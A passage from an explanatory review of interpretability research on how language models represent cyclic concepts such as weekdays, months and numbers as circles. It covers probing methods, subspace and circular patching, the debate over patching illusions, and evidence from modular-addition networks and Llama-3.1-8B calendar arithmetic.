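For each candidate shape, the method finds the linear projection whose distances best match those of the shape. It then measures the mismatch, called stress, on held-out points. Tiblias and colleagues compare seven candidates, including straight and logarithmic lines, semicircles, circles and unordered clusters. Their dates cover the whole year, which gives far more positions than the twelve month names. The method finds a clear circular projection of these dates.

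They warn, however, that the stress scores for different shapes are often close. They name a preferred shape only if its average score, over five repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, is the best and differs significantly from that of every alternative. This is a higher standard than showing that a circular probe has low error, but it still only picks the best of the shapes on the list.

### Learning the targets along with the readouts

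A circular probe assumes that the useful functions of a concept are one cosine and one sine. Modell's Manifold Probe instead learns the useful functions from the data. Linear field probing, from *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum and colleagues, 2025), is an earlier related method. According to Modell, it divides the concept into discrete values and fits a classifier for each, whereas the Manifold Probe fits smooth functions. The Yocum paper also proves that the shape of a concept's embedding fully determines which functions of the concept a linear readout can recover.

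The probe looks for a function f of the concept value that a linear readout of the activation can predict well. Given n pairs of an activation **x**_i and a value z_i, it minimises

Σ (f(z_i) − **w** · **x**_i − b)² + λ_w ‖**w**‖² + λ_f J(f).

The sum is the prediction error. The second term penalises large weights, and J(f), the integral of the squared second derivative, penalises functions that bend sharply. The two λ values set the strength of the penalties. Because f = 0 would be trivial to predict, Modell requires f to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. After the best function is found, the procedure is repeated to find the next best one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

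To make this solvable, Modell writes f as a weighted sum of simple building-block functions, f(z) = **β** · **h**(z). For a timeline these are splines, which are smooth curves made from short polynomial pieces. For a cycle, the pieces would have to join up at the ends. Let **X** hold the activations and **H** the building-block values for each example, both with their averages subtracted. The solutions are then the vectors **β** that satisfy

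**M β** = ν **Σ β**,

where

- **M** = **H**ᵀ(**I** − **A**)**H** + λ_f **S**
- **A** = **X**(**X**ᵀ**X** + λ_w **I**)⁻¹**X**ᵀ
- **Σ** = **H**ᵀ**H**/n.

The matrix **A** turns any list of targets into their linear predictions from the activations, so **I** − **A** gives the residuals. **S** expresses the bending penalty in terms of **β**. Minimising the objective is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves directly. Each eigenvalue ν is the value of the objective for its function, so the functions with the smallest eigenvalues are the most predictable.

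Alternating between two ordinary regressions gives the same answer. One step fits the readout to the current function, and the other refits the function to the readout's predictions. Modell prefers this in practice because it allows the penalties to be chosen during the fitting, using a standard statistical criterion.

On a perfectly symmetric ring, the method reduces to circular probing. Every rotation leaves the problem unchanged, so the solutions are cosine and sine pairs, one for each harmonic in the activations. An uneven ring would produce distorted waves, whose shape would show where the ring is uneven.

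Modell tested the probe on time and space in Llama 2-7b, an older open model from Meta. Neither concept is periodic in these data. One dataset had 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the other had 17,381 places in the United States. Gurnee and Tegmark had assembled both in earlier work, which showed that a linear readout could predict a work's release date or a place's coordinates. Modell fed the model each name, recorded the activation at the last token, and used half of each dataset for fitting and half for testing.

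For time, the most predictable function was almost exactly the year at every layer, so its R² closely followed that of a direct regression on the release date. The probe also found functions that a direct regression would miss. At layer 16, Modell rotated the first five functions into combinations that were each close to zero over most of the timeline and roughly separated the decades. Their R² values on the test half were 0.44, 0.42, 0.39, 0.37 and 0.34.

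These scores are moderate, and each readout leaves more than half of its function's variance unexplained. A rotation redistributes predictability among the five functions but should leave the total about the same, so the original five should also average about 0.39. The function close to the year scores above that average, and some of the others score below it.

For space, three functions were much more predictable than the rest at every layer, and the best had a higher R² than either latitude or longitude. After a similar rotation of the top 32 functions, many picked out individual states. A probe trained to predict only latitude and longitude would have shown that the model represents location, but it would have missed the functions that were easiest to predict from the activations.

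The test half contained new works but no new years, so the scores do not show how well the probe would predict a year absent from its training data. Modell estimates that the method might need tens of thousands of examples for large models, and suggests first reducing the activations to their principal components when there are fewer. With only seven possible days, the smoothness penalty does little to constrain the learned functions, which need the same shuffled-order and held-out-day checks as a circular probe.

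### Reading directions and writing directions

The Manifold Probe produces two vectors for each function. The reading direction **w** contains the weights that best predict the function from an activation. The writing direction **u** comes from the reverse regression, which predicts the activation from the function, and describes how the activation changes, on average, when the function increases.

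A case with two dimensions shows why they differ. Suppose the first coordinate of the activation is the concept plus some unrelated quantity, and the second is the unrelated quantity alone:

x₁ = concept + other, x₂ = other.

The best readout is x₁ − x₂, which cancels the unrelated quantity and recovers the concept exactly, so the reading direction is (1, −1). But raising the concept by 1 changes only x₁, so the writing direction is (1, 0). Adding half of (1, −1) instead would also raise the readout by 1, but it would lower the unrelated quantity by a half.

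Modell's formulas for the two vectors imply a simple relation between them:

**w** = n(**X**ᵀ**X** + λ_w **I**)⁻¹ **u**.

Apart from the penalty, the matrix in brackets is n times the covariance of the activations, which measures how much they vary in each direction and how variations in different directions are correlated. Inverting it gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for any reason. The two vectors line up if the activations vary equally in all directions or if **u** is one of the principal components. They also line up as λ_w becomes very large, but the readout then predicts less well.

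Training pushes a circular probe's readouts towards a unit circle, so a plot of them will look round even if the ring in the activations is stretched or uneven. To see the actual ring, one has to plot the centroids or calculate the writing directions. When all days are equally common, the writing direction for the cosine is twice the average of the product of cos θ and the centred activation. The formula for the sine uses sin θ instead.

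For writing directions, Modell assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text. If prompts about July also mention heat more often, the average change from January to July includes the change from cold to heat, and so does the writing direction. A writing direction for release dates could similarly include changes in musical style from decade to decade. Balanced prompts, which put every month into the same sentences, remove most of this problem.

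The distinction between reading and writing directions matters when researchers use a probe to edit activations. Modell steers with the writing directions. Engels and colleagues replace the activation with the average over all prompts, then add the smallest step that gives both readouts their target values. That step lies in the plane of the reading directions. Feucht and colleagues scale the reading weights to length 1, then add multiples of them. If the original weights are shorter than that, the readout moves less than intended, which could explain part of the tenfold increase in radius that Feucht and colleagues needed.

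A comparison by Engels and colleagues suggests that the choice of plane affects how well a circular probe works at other layers. They fitted one probe to the principal components of layer 8 in Mistral 7B, and another within the weekday plane that their sparse autoencoder had found there. They used each probe to change the day, then subtracted the model's score for the new answer from its score for the original one, so a lower result means a stronger effect. At layer 8 the principal-component probe did slightly better, averaging −2.58 against −2.01. When they applied the same probes at layer 6, the principal-component probe had almost no effect, at 0.03, while the autoencoder probe still gave −2.32. This may be because the principal-component probe had fitted variation specific to layer 8. Engels and colleagues tentatively suggest that the autoencoder is finding "true" features of the model,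 or at least more robust ones.

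## What happens when only the circular part of an activation is replaced?

A probe can read the day from an activation even if later layers never use the numbers it reads. To find out whether they do, researchers change those numbers and see how the output changes. The basic method is activation patching, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain with an example about landmarks:

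1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation at a chosen place.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the activation at that place with the stored one.
3. Check whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris.

If the answer changes, the stored activation carries something about the landmark that the rest of the model uses. But it also carries everything else about its prompt, so the result doesn't show which part mattered. Subspace patching narrows this down by replacing only the part that lies in a chosen subspace. If the rows of **V** are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

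**x**_new = **x**_B + **V**ᵀ**V**(**x**_A − **x**_B).

For a weekday circle, **V** has two rows. The patch moves the activation to another day's position in the circle's plane and leaves the other dimensions unchanged.

### The circular patch

Engels and colleagues changed this procedure in two ways. They took the target position from the day's label instead of from a second run, and they replaced everything outside the plane with its average. To change Monday to Thursday in "Two days from Monday is", their method has four steps:

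1. Fit a circular probe, **PW**, to the top five principal components of the activations at the day's token.
2. Average the activations at that token over all prompts in the task, giving **x̄**.
3. Add to **x̄** the smallest step within those five components that makes the probe read (−0.90, 0.43), the ideal point for Thursday.
4. Put the result in place of the Monday activation and run the remaining layers.

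They print the formula for the third step as

**x**_new = **x̄** + **W**ᵀ**P**⁺(circle(α′) − **x̄**).

Here α′ is the target day and circle(α′) is its cosine and sine. **P**⁺, the pseudoinverse of **P**, turns a change in the two readouts into the smallest matching change in the five components. The subtraction can't be carried out as printed, because circle(α′) has two numbers and **x̄** has 4,096. A consistent version passes the average through the probe first:

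**x**_new = **x̄** + **W**ᵀ**P**⁺(circle(α′) − **PWx̄**).

Applying **PW** to both sides confirms that this version does what the steps describe. Because **WW**ᵀ and **PP**⁺ are identity matrices, the two **PWx̄** terms cancel and the probe outputs exactly circle(α′). If the activations are centred before the probe is fitted, the probe already maps the average to zero and the step is just **W**ᵀ**P**⁺circle(α′).

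The formula does not include the original prompt's activation, so at a given layer, every weekday prompt with the same target receives the same vector at the day's token. The whole weekday experiment therefore uses only seven vectors per layer. The duration is still available to the model because the word "Two" has its own token.

### Effects on the answers

Engels and colleagues ran the patch on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using the same 49 weekday prompts and 144 month prompts as for the probes. Each weekday prompt had the six other days as targets, and each month prompt had the eleven other months, which makes 294 weekday patches and 1,584 month patches at each layer.

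Without any patch, Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday prompts and 125 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 weekday prompts and 143 month prompts correctly. Mistral's weekday errors were mostly on questions about long durations. It got every question about one or two days right and every question about seven days wrong. Both models failed at the same arithmetic in plain notation, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

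Engels and colleagues compared the circular patch with three others:

- replacing the whole activation at the day's token with the one from a prompt about the target day;
- replacing only its top five principal components and leaving the rest unchanged;
- replacing the whole activation with the average.

The measure is again the model's score (logit) for the original answer minus its score for the new one, averaged over all patches. A negative value means the model scores the new answer higher on average.

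In the early layers, the circular patch had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation, in both models and on both tasks. The evidence was strongest for weekdays. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17. By then, attention heads have copied the day to the last token of the prompt, so patching the day's own token has little effect.

Averaging alone can't explain a negative result in the early layers. Once the average replaces the day, the scores for a given duration hardly depend on which day the prompt named. Each pair of days appears twice in the experiment, once in each direction, so the remaining differences cancel. Any preference for the new answer must therefore come from the two numbers that the circular patch adds.

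The circular patch sometimes had a larger effect than replacing all five principal components, even though its plane lies inside the space they span. The five-component patch leaves the rest of the original activation in place, including any other traces of the original day, while the circular patch averages those traces out. Because the patches treat the rest of the activation differently, the comparison doesn't show that two dimensions work better than five.

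The measure doesn't show how often the new answer came first. For one target and one duration, the six possible original days lead to nearly the same patched run, so averaging over them compares the new answer's score with the mean score of the other six. Mistral's value of −2.58 at layer 8 corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer over a typical alternative, but one neighbouring day could still score higher.

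The planes from the sparse autoencoder are a useful check because the autoencoder learned its dictionary from over a billion tokens of general text, without day labels or the task's answers. At layer 8, patching in its weekday plane had only a slightly smaller effect than patching in the plane fitted to the task's own principal components. At the neighbouring layers, its effect was also only slightly smaller than that of probes fitted separately to each layer.

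The principal-component plane from layer 8 had almost no effect at layer 6, so the procedure doesn't work in just any plane. Even a plane that works well at one layer can have little effect two layers earlier.

### Changing the radius and the angle

Every target in the main experiment lies on the unit circle. In another test, at layer 5 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside it. They used 100 angles and 21 radii from 0 to 2, and recorded which day got the highest score at each point. They repeated this for several durations.

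If the radius doesn't affect the answer, a map of the results should consist of seven wedges that meet near the centre, each covering one range of angles. Changing the duration should move each answer to a different wedge. Engels and colleagues concluded from their maps that Mistral uses the plane as a two-dimensional representation in which the angle encodes the day.

The sweep rules out some simpler accounts, such as one in which the model uses only the cosine, because the cosine is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. But later layers could produce the wedges without calculating an angle, by scoring each day with the dot product of the activation and that day's direction, then selecting the day with the highest score. The map also records only the model's top answer, so it can't show whether a larger radius makes the model more confident.

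### What averaging out the rest leaves untested

Engels and colleagues summed up these results on a conference poster as "Yes, the circle is causal!" The experiments support this in the sense that changing the two numbers changes the answer predictably. This does not establish whether the model depends on the circle when the rest of the activation is intact.

They averaged out the rest because the effect was weaker when they didn't. They attribute this to the model also computing the answer from other parts of the activation. Some of those parts may belong to the same loop. If the loop bends out of its plane, changing only the first harmonic leaves the second and third at their values for the original day, so the activation contains conflicting information about the day.

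Makelov and colleagues point out that a patch can fail even when it overwrites a feature the model really uses. The model may also store the feature elsewhere, or backup components may become active when the feature is changed. Averaging addresses this by removing the competing signals at that token, but the model then runs on an activation that no prompt produces, a mean over all the days and durations with one day's position added.

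The added position may also be too large. Least squares shrinks the readouts when the fit is imperfect, so the readouts for real Thursdays fall somewhat inside the unit circle on average, while the patch puts every Thursday exactly on it.

The results therefore show that the circle is sufficient to set the answer in this altered state, but not that it is necessary. A test of necessity would replace the part of the activation in the circle's plane with its average and keep everything else. If the model still answered correctly, the other dimensions would be enough on their own.

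In an appendix, Engels and colleagues set a stricter standard for sufficiency. They define a "representation space" as a subspace for which an ordinary patch always works. For every pair of prompts in the set, replacing the first prompt's activation in that subspace with the second's, and leaving the rest unchanged, must make the model give the second prompt's answer. The whole activation space trivially meets this definition, so the useful case is the smallest subspace that does. The reported weekday results don't establish that the circle's plane meets it, because the patch needed the averaging for its full effect.

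### Can a patch create the pathway it seems to find?

A patch can also succeed when the model makes no use of the chosen subspace in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues show how with a tiny network that copies its input. From an input x it computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and then outputs twice the second number plus the third:

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first hidden number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction causally disconnected. The second can affect the output but is always 0, which makes its direction dormant. The third varies with the input and affects the output.

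An input of 1 gives the hidden numbers (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If we patch from the input of 5 into the input of 1, replacing only the first number or only the second leaves the output at 1. But patching along the diagonal between them, (1, 1, 0)/√2, produces (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The variation in the disconnected first number has pushed the dormant second number away from 0. Patching the third number would give the same output, but this patch leaves that number unchanged.

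Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small. Each sentence in the task names two people, then says that one of them, again by name, gives something away, and the model should finish it with the other person's name. They searched for one direction that carries the order of the two names using distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace so that patching it changes the output in a chosen way.

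They searched an MLP layer, which processes each token separately and adds its result to the residual stream, and the residual stream just after that layer. Earlier research had found that the MLP layer contributes little to the task. The table shows the percentage reduction in the score gap between the right and wrong names (100 per cent means that the gap disappears on average) and the share of answers that flipped.

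| Part replaced | Reduction in score gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction in the MLP had a far larger effect than patching the whole activation. Most of that effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. The residual-stream direction lost little of its effect in the same test. MLP layers are prone to this problem because they compress 3,072 hidden numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions cannot influence the output. Makelov and colleagues consider patches in the residual stream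 less risky. They also show that the problem can occur in subspaces with more than one dimension, so patching a plane does not prevent it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They consider these effects facts about how networks spread information over many dimensions. Representations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so in their view a good explanation can fail a test that removes the disconnected part.

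Wu and colleagues use the third number in the copying network as their example, which both sides accept as a faithful direction. The part of this direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so 80 per cent of the effect is lost. But that figure depends on leaving the vector at its own length, which is less than 1. An ordinary patch uses a unit vector, which gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues state that normalising would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss.

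The test doesn't work on the corrected example either. The network has a single output, so only the part of a direction along (0, 2, 1) can affect it. The supposedly illusory diagonal therefore also passes, with a score of 5. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction between the two directions is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden numbers can swap their roles. They argue that the distinction is meaningful in a real transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

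Wu and colleagues also criticise the language-model evidence. GPT-2 solves the name task 91.6 per cent of the time, so they regard a patch that flips only 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything. In their own study of the Alpaca model, patches produced the predicted answer about 85 per cent of the time. Makelov and colleagues defend using the score gap because several components often contribute to one answer. A component that closes half the gap matters even if it can't flip the answer alone, since three such components together would flip it.

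The circular patch is less exposed to this problem than the MLP example because it acts on the model's hidden state between layers, and its probe is trained on day labels rather than on the patch's effect on the output. Restricting the patch to the top principal components also helps, because any component with nonzero variance is orthogonal to directions in which the activations never vary. In the copying network, the only component with nonzero variance is (1, 0, 1)/√2, which leaves out the dormant number, and patching along it correctly gives (5, 0, 5).

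This protection is incomplete, because a dormant direction in a real model may vary slightly. The probe's step can also combine the five components in proportions that no day produces. Engels and colleagues report that much of the straight-line variation at the day's token comes from the duration, so some of the five components probably encode the duration.

### How much freedom should the coordinates have?

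A patching method with enough freedom can succeed even when the account of the model behind the patch is false. The benchmark *CausalGym* (2024) compares methods on linguistic tasks, using the Pythia family of models. Distributed alignment search had the strongest effects, but it could also make the models produce arbitrary pairings of inputs and outputs. The benchmark includes a control task that measures this ability, and adjusting for it narrowed the method's lead. All the features were linear, so restricting a patch to a linear subspace is not enough to prevent this problem.

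A comparable control for the circular patch would fit the probe to the days in a shuffled order and repeat the interventions. If these patches changed the answers just as well, the original result would show that the plane distinguishes the days, but not that their calendar order around the circle matters. Engels and colleagues did not include this control among their baselines.

The problem is much worse when the coordinates can be non-linear. Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a given algorithm, using an alignment map to match the algorithm's variables with parts of the activation. The researcher changes a variable through this map and checks whether the network's output changes as it would in the algorithm. Most studies restrict the map to linear functions, although the framework doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues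 (2025) prove that without this restriction, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm.

For example, if every prompt produces a different activation, a sufficiently complex map can identify the prompt from its activation, compute the answer the proposed algorithm would give after the change, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer. The test then succeeds because the map has done the calculation. The test could therefore appear to confirm an algorithm the model doesn't use, such as adding days by first sorting them alphabetically.

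Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss features that the model stores in a curved form, while an unrestricted map makes the test meaningless. They see no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy, and they conclude that causal abstraction needs a further assumption about how models encode information.

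Their proof doesn't directly undermine the circular patch. The conversion from a day to a cosine and sine is non-linear, but Engels and colleagues fixed it before fitting anything, and the rest of the map is linear. The objection is stronger against a curve whose shape the researcher learns from the data. Researchers can limit their freedom to choose that shape by fitting the curve without some of the concept's values, then testing whether patching to the predicted positions of those values produces the right answers.

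## Does the model compute with the circle that the probe finds?

Patching the weekday circle changes the answer, but this doesn't show how the model gets from "Friday" and "three days" to "Monday". The model might rotate the circle by three days, or it might use the circle only to represent the day named in the prompt and do the calculation in some other form. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best current evidence favours the second explanation.

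### Small networks that add on a circle

The first account describes some small networks trained on nothing but modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network learned to place each number on several circles. On each circle the number a has the angle wa, where w is a different multiple of 360/113 degrees. The attention and MLP layers then combine the points for a and b using two standard identities:

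- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These give the position of the sum on the circle without calculating any angle. The output layer scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder.

On the slowest circle, where w is 360/113 degrees, this score is almost the same for the right answer (1) and its neighbours (0.998). The network instead used five faster circles, where w is 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360/113 degrees. If all five count equally, their scores add up to 5 for the right answer and about −2 for either neighbour.

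Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the error sharply, while removing everything else lowered the error by 70 per cent. This network therefore does compute with the circles. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same kind of calculation in an image-generating network trained on pictures of modular sums.

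Even in networks this small, circular inputs don't determine the algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method above the "clock" and describe a second one, the "pizza", which starts from the same circles. It averages the points for a and b, which gives

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum, so the network has to double the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies how the MLP layer does this and describes it as a form of numerical integration.

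Unlike the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. If a network uses the pizza algorithm, its score for the right answer should therefore shrink as a and b approach opposite sides. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network whose attention was held constant. When they kept one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the output scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such networks share a single algorithm at a more abstract level.

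Some circles in these networks do almost nothing. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied had a sixth frequency in its embeddings that later parts of the network barely used. Zhong and colleagues found six circles in their pizza network, and a probe could read a number from any of them. Yet the network reached 99.7 per cent accuracy with only three of the circles, and 16.7 per cent with only the other three. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the weaker three formed early in training to cover the pairs that the first three confuse, and later lost that role.

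The opposite mistake is to miss a circle by putting the values in the wrong order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines networks trained on modular multiplication, whose number representations had seemed to need nearly every frequency. Multiplication becomes addition if each nonzero number is written as a power of a suitable base and replaced by its exponent. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, so 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, and adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁶, which is 1. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the paper finds only a few frequencies, and the network adds the exponents on the corresponding circles.

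### A line and four circles for ordinary numbers

Large language models learn arithmetic from general text, so they could use quite different methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of nine functions: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They called the resulting curve a generalised helix because it goes round circles while advancing along a line.

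To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a sum a′ + b, replaced the activation for a′ with the fitted helix point for a, and measured how much the score for the answer a + b rose. They compared this with several other replacements. The table gives the largest rise at any layer for each.

| Replacement for the first number | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| Actual activation for a | 8.34 |
| Line and four circles | 7.21 |
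| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovers about 86 per cent of the full effect, and most of that comes from the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark also ran the control that the weekday patch lacked. When they fitted the helix to the numbers in a shuffled order, the patch stopped working. Removing the helix dimensions did roughly as much damage as removing the whole activation, which suggests that GPT-J depends on them for addition. On three other tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the principal components, so it probably leaves out some of what the model stores about numbers.

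They argue that all three models add with a version of the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. At some layers, the nine-function helix for the sum predicts the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 principal components do.

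GPT-J's mistakes also fit this description. Of its wrong answers, 46 per cent are 10 too low and 28 per cent are 10 too high. An error of 10 leaves the position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 unchanged, and moves it by only 36 degrees on the circle with period 100.

Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the model has circles for the inputs and the sum, but not how it gets from the inputs to the sum, because they could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that defines the clock algorithm. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. They suspect that Llama's different type of MLP allows it to use additional methods.

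### Where Llama combines a month and a duration

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and 24-hour time, with durations of up to two full cycles. They also gave the model plain sums.

Llama's accuracy on these questions counts against rotation. If the model rotated around a circle, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January. But Llama correctly answered all the month questions whose answer fell within the same year, and only 55 per cent of those whose answer passed December. The figures were 100 and 61 per cent for hours, and 95 and 65 per cent for weekdays, counting Monday as the first day. Questions that wrap round also tend to have longer durations, which could account for some of the gap.

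To find where the model combines the two inputs, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), the subspace-learning method that Makelov and colleagues had applied to GPT-2. For the starting month, it works as follows:

1. Take two prompts, such as "six months after October" and "two months after April".
2. Work out the answer if only the starting month changed. Putting October into the second prompt gives "two months after October", which is December.
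3. Replace the second prompt's activation within a candidate subspace with the first prompt's, using the subspace patch described earlier.
4. Adjust the subspace to make December more likely, leaving the model's weights fixed, and repeat over many pairs.

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs for which the patched model gives the predicted answer. One can use the same procedure to look for the duration or the final answer. For each task, Feucht and colleagues drew 4,096 pairs from prompts that Llama answers correctly and set aside 512 for testing. They searched separately at each layer, before and after the MLP, always at the prompt's last token.

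The results changed abruptly at the MLP in layer 18. Just before it, subspaces of 8 to 16 dimensions gave accuracies of 93 to 99 per cent for both the starting value and the duration in all three cyclic tasks. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points. Patching the answer now worked, with accuracies of 85 per cent for months, 98 for weekdays and 94 for hours. For plain sums, the two inputs were harder to separate before the MLP, with accuracies of 62 and 64 per cent, but accuracy for the answer afterwards was 97 per cent.

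Yet the circle for the answer appears reliably at that token only in layers 22 to 25. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the mechanism at layer 18 does not rely on the month or weekday circle. The lack of a reliable circle at layer 18 is only moderate evidence for this, because their circular probes searched the top five principal components and would miss a circle outside them.

High interchange accuracy also calls for some caution, because an eight-dimensional subspace of Llama's activations has tens of thousands of adjustable numbers and the test pairs use the same months and durations as the training pairs. Patching between tasks is a harder test because each subspace was trained on only one task.

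### Patching between "6+8=" and "six months after August"

If Llama treats August as 8, both prompts should produce 14 at layer 18. Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching activations from one task into the other, within a subspace that combines the two tasks' answer subspaces.

In one direction, they patched the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, expecting the answer "February", the fourteenth month counting from January. These patches gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time in each of the three cyclic tasks. For months, the patched model was about as accurate as the unpatched model on sums of the same size.

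The opposite patch, which moves the activation from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, is more revealing. It should make the model output 14, the sum of 6 and 8. Over 60 per cent of patches from month questions produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, and none made the model output a month. Questions with the same answer gave different numbers if their sums differed. For example, two questions whose answer is March gave 3 and 15. A twelve-month circle puts 3 and 15 at the same point, so it can't be the source of this difference.

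The patch also shows where many of the errors arise. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but the patch can still recover 30, the correct sum. Across the month questions that Llama answered wrongly, 63 per cent of patches gave the correct sum. In these cases the model apparently adds correctly but fails to convert the sum into a month.

Patching in a sum of 14 also raised the probability of 114, and sometimes made 114 more likely than 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't have to represent hundreds to answer questions about months, because the sums are small. The result is consistent with the six circles they recovered from plain sums, which can't separate 14 from 114 because the two numbers have the same position on every circle.

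The weekday results are less clear. Patches from weekday questions into sums gave numbers four too high, as though Monday were 5 instead of 1. When Feucht and colleagues steered weekday answers, they got the best results by counting Saturday as 0. These numberings agree if the model treats the steered values 0 to 6 as 10 to 16, which have the same angles at the three periods changed in steering. Feucht and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and say they do not understand how Llama numbers the days.

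### Steering the sum

Feucht and colleagues then changed the sum directly, using Fourier probes trained only on plain addition. Suppose the prompt is "What is four months after March?", so the sum is 7 and the answer is July. To change the answer to June, they set the sum to 6:

1. At the last token after layer 18, read the sine and cosine for each period T and calculate the radius r.
2. Find the target angle, which is 6 × 360/T degrees.
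3. Multiply the radius by a factor α, and use it with the target angle to calculate the new sine and cosine.
4. Add the difference between the new and old readings along the probe directions, then run the remaining layers.

For months they changed five periods.

| Period | Angle for 7 (degrees) | Angle for 6 (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 0 |
| 5 | 144 | 72 |
| 10 | 252 | 216 |
| 20 | 126 | 108 |
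| 50 | 50.4 | 43.2 |

Probes fitted to sums such as "8+5=" could steer answers about the calendar, which supports the idea that these tasks share a representation of the total. But the steering was reliable only on average across prompts. For example, it worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

These results also depend on setting α to 10. If the circles contained all the information about the sum, turning them at their normal size should be enough. The short probe weights discussed earlier can explain the large α only if the experiment followed the formula in the main text. The algorithm in the paper's appendix corrects for the weights' length, so if Feucht and colleagues used it, they enlarged the circles tenfold.

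The patches between tasks used activations at their natural size and often worked, which suggests that the DAS subspaces contain information about the sum that the Fourier planes miss. Other parts of the activation may also still support the original answer, and multiplying the radius by ten can overwhelm them, as a very long steering vector can. The steering result therefore shows that these planes can control the answer, but not that they normally control it alone.

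Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by members of the same team, makes the stronger claim that steering proves the network uses these circles as "real computational objects". It qualifies this in a footnote, which acknowledges that the team enlarged the circles to many times their natural size and calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

### Twenty-eight neurons

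Evidence from individual neurons does not rely on enlarged circles. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18's MLP whose output lies largely within the answer subspace for plain addition. They found 28, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's neurons. When they searched with the subspaces for the other tasks, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

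They then set either these neurons or all the others in the same MLP to zero. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with durations limited to one cycle for the first three tasks.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 |
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |

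The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to these tasks. Accuracy without them is still well above chance, so other parts of the model must contribute to the answers. This may be another reason steering needed such a large factor.

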